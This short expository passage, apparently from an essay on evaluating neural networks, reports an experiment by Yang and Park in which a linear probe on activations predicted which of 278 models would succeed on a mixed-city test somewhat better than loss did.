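Inspecting a network's internals could cover more questions than either a proof or a measurement, since it might reveal a problem that has not yet affected any output. Yang and Park tried a simple version of this. Before any fine-tuning, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict which of their 278 models would do well on the mixed-city test. The top tenth by this measure contained 7 of the 15 successful models, while the tenth with the lowest loss contained 2. The probe was clearly more informative than the loss, but more than half of the successful models fell outside its top tenth, and most of the models in that tenth did not succeed.
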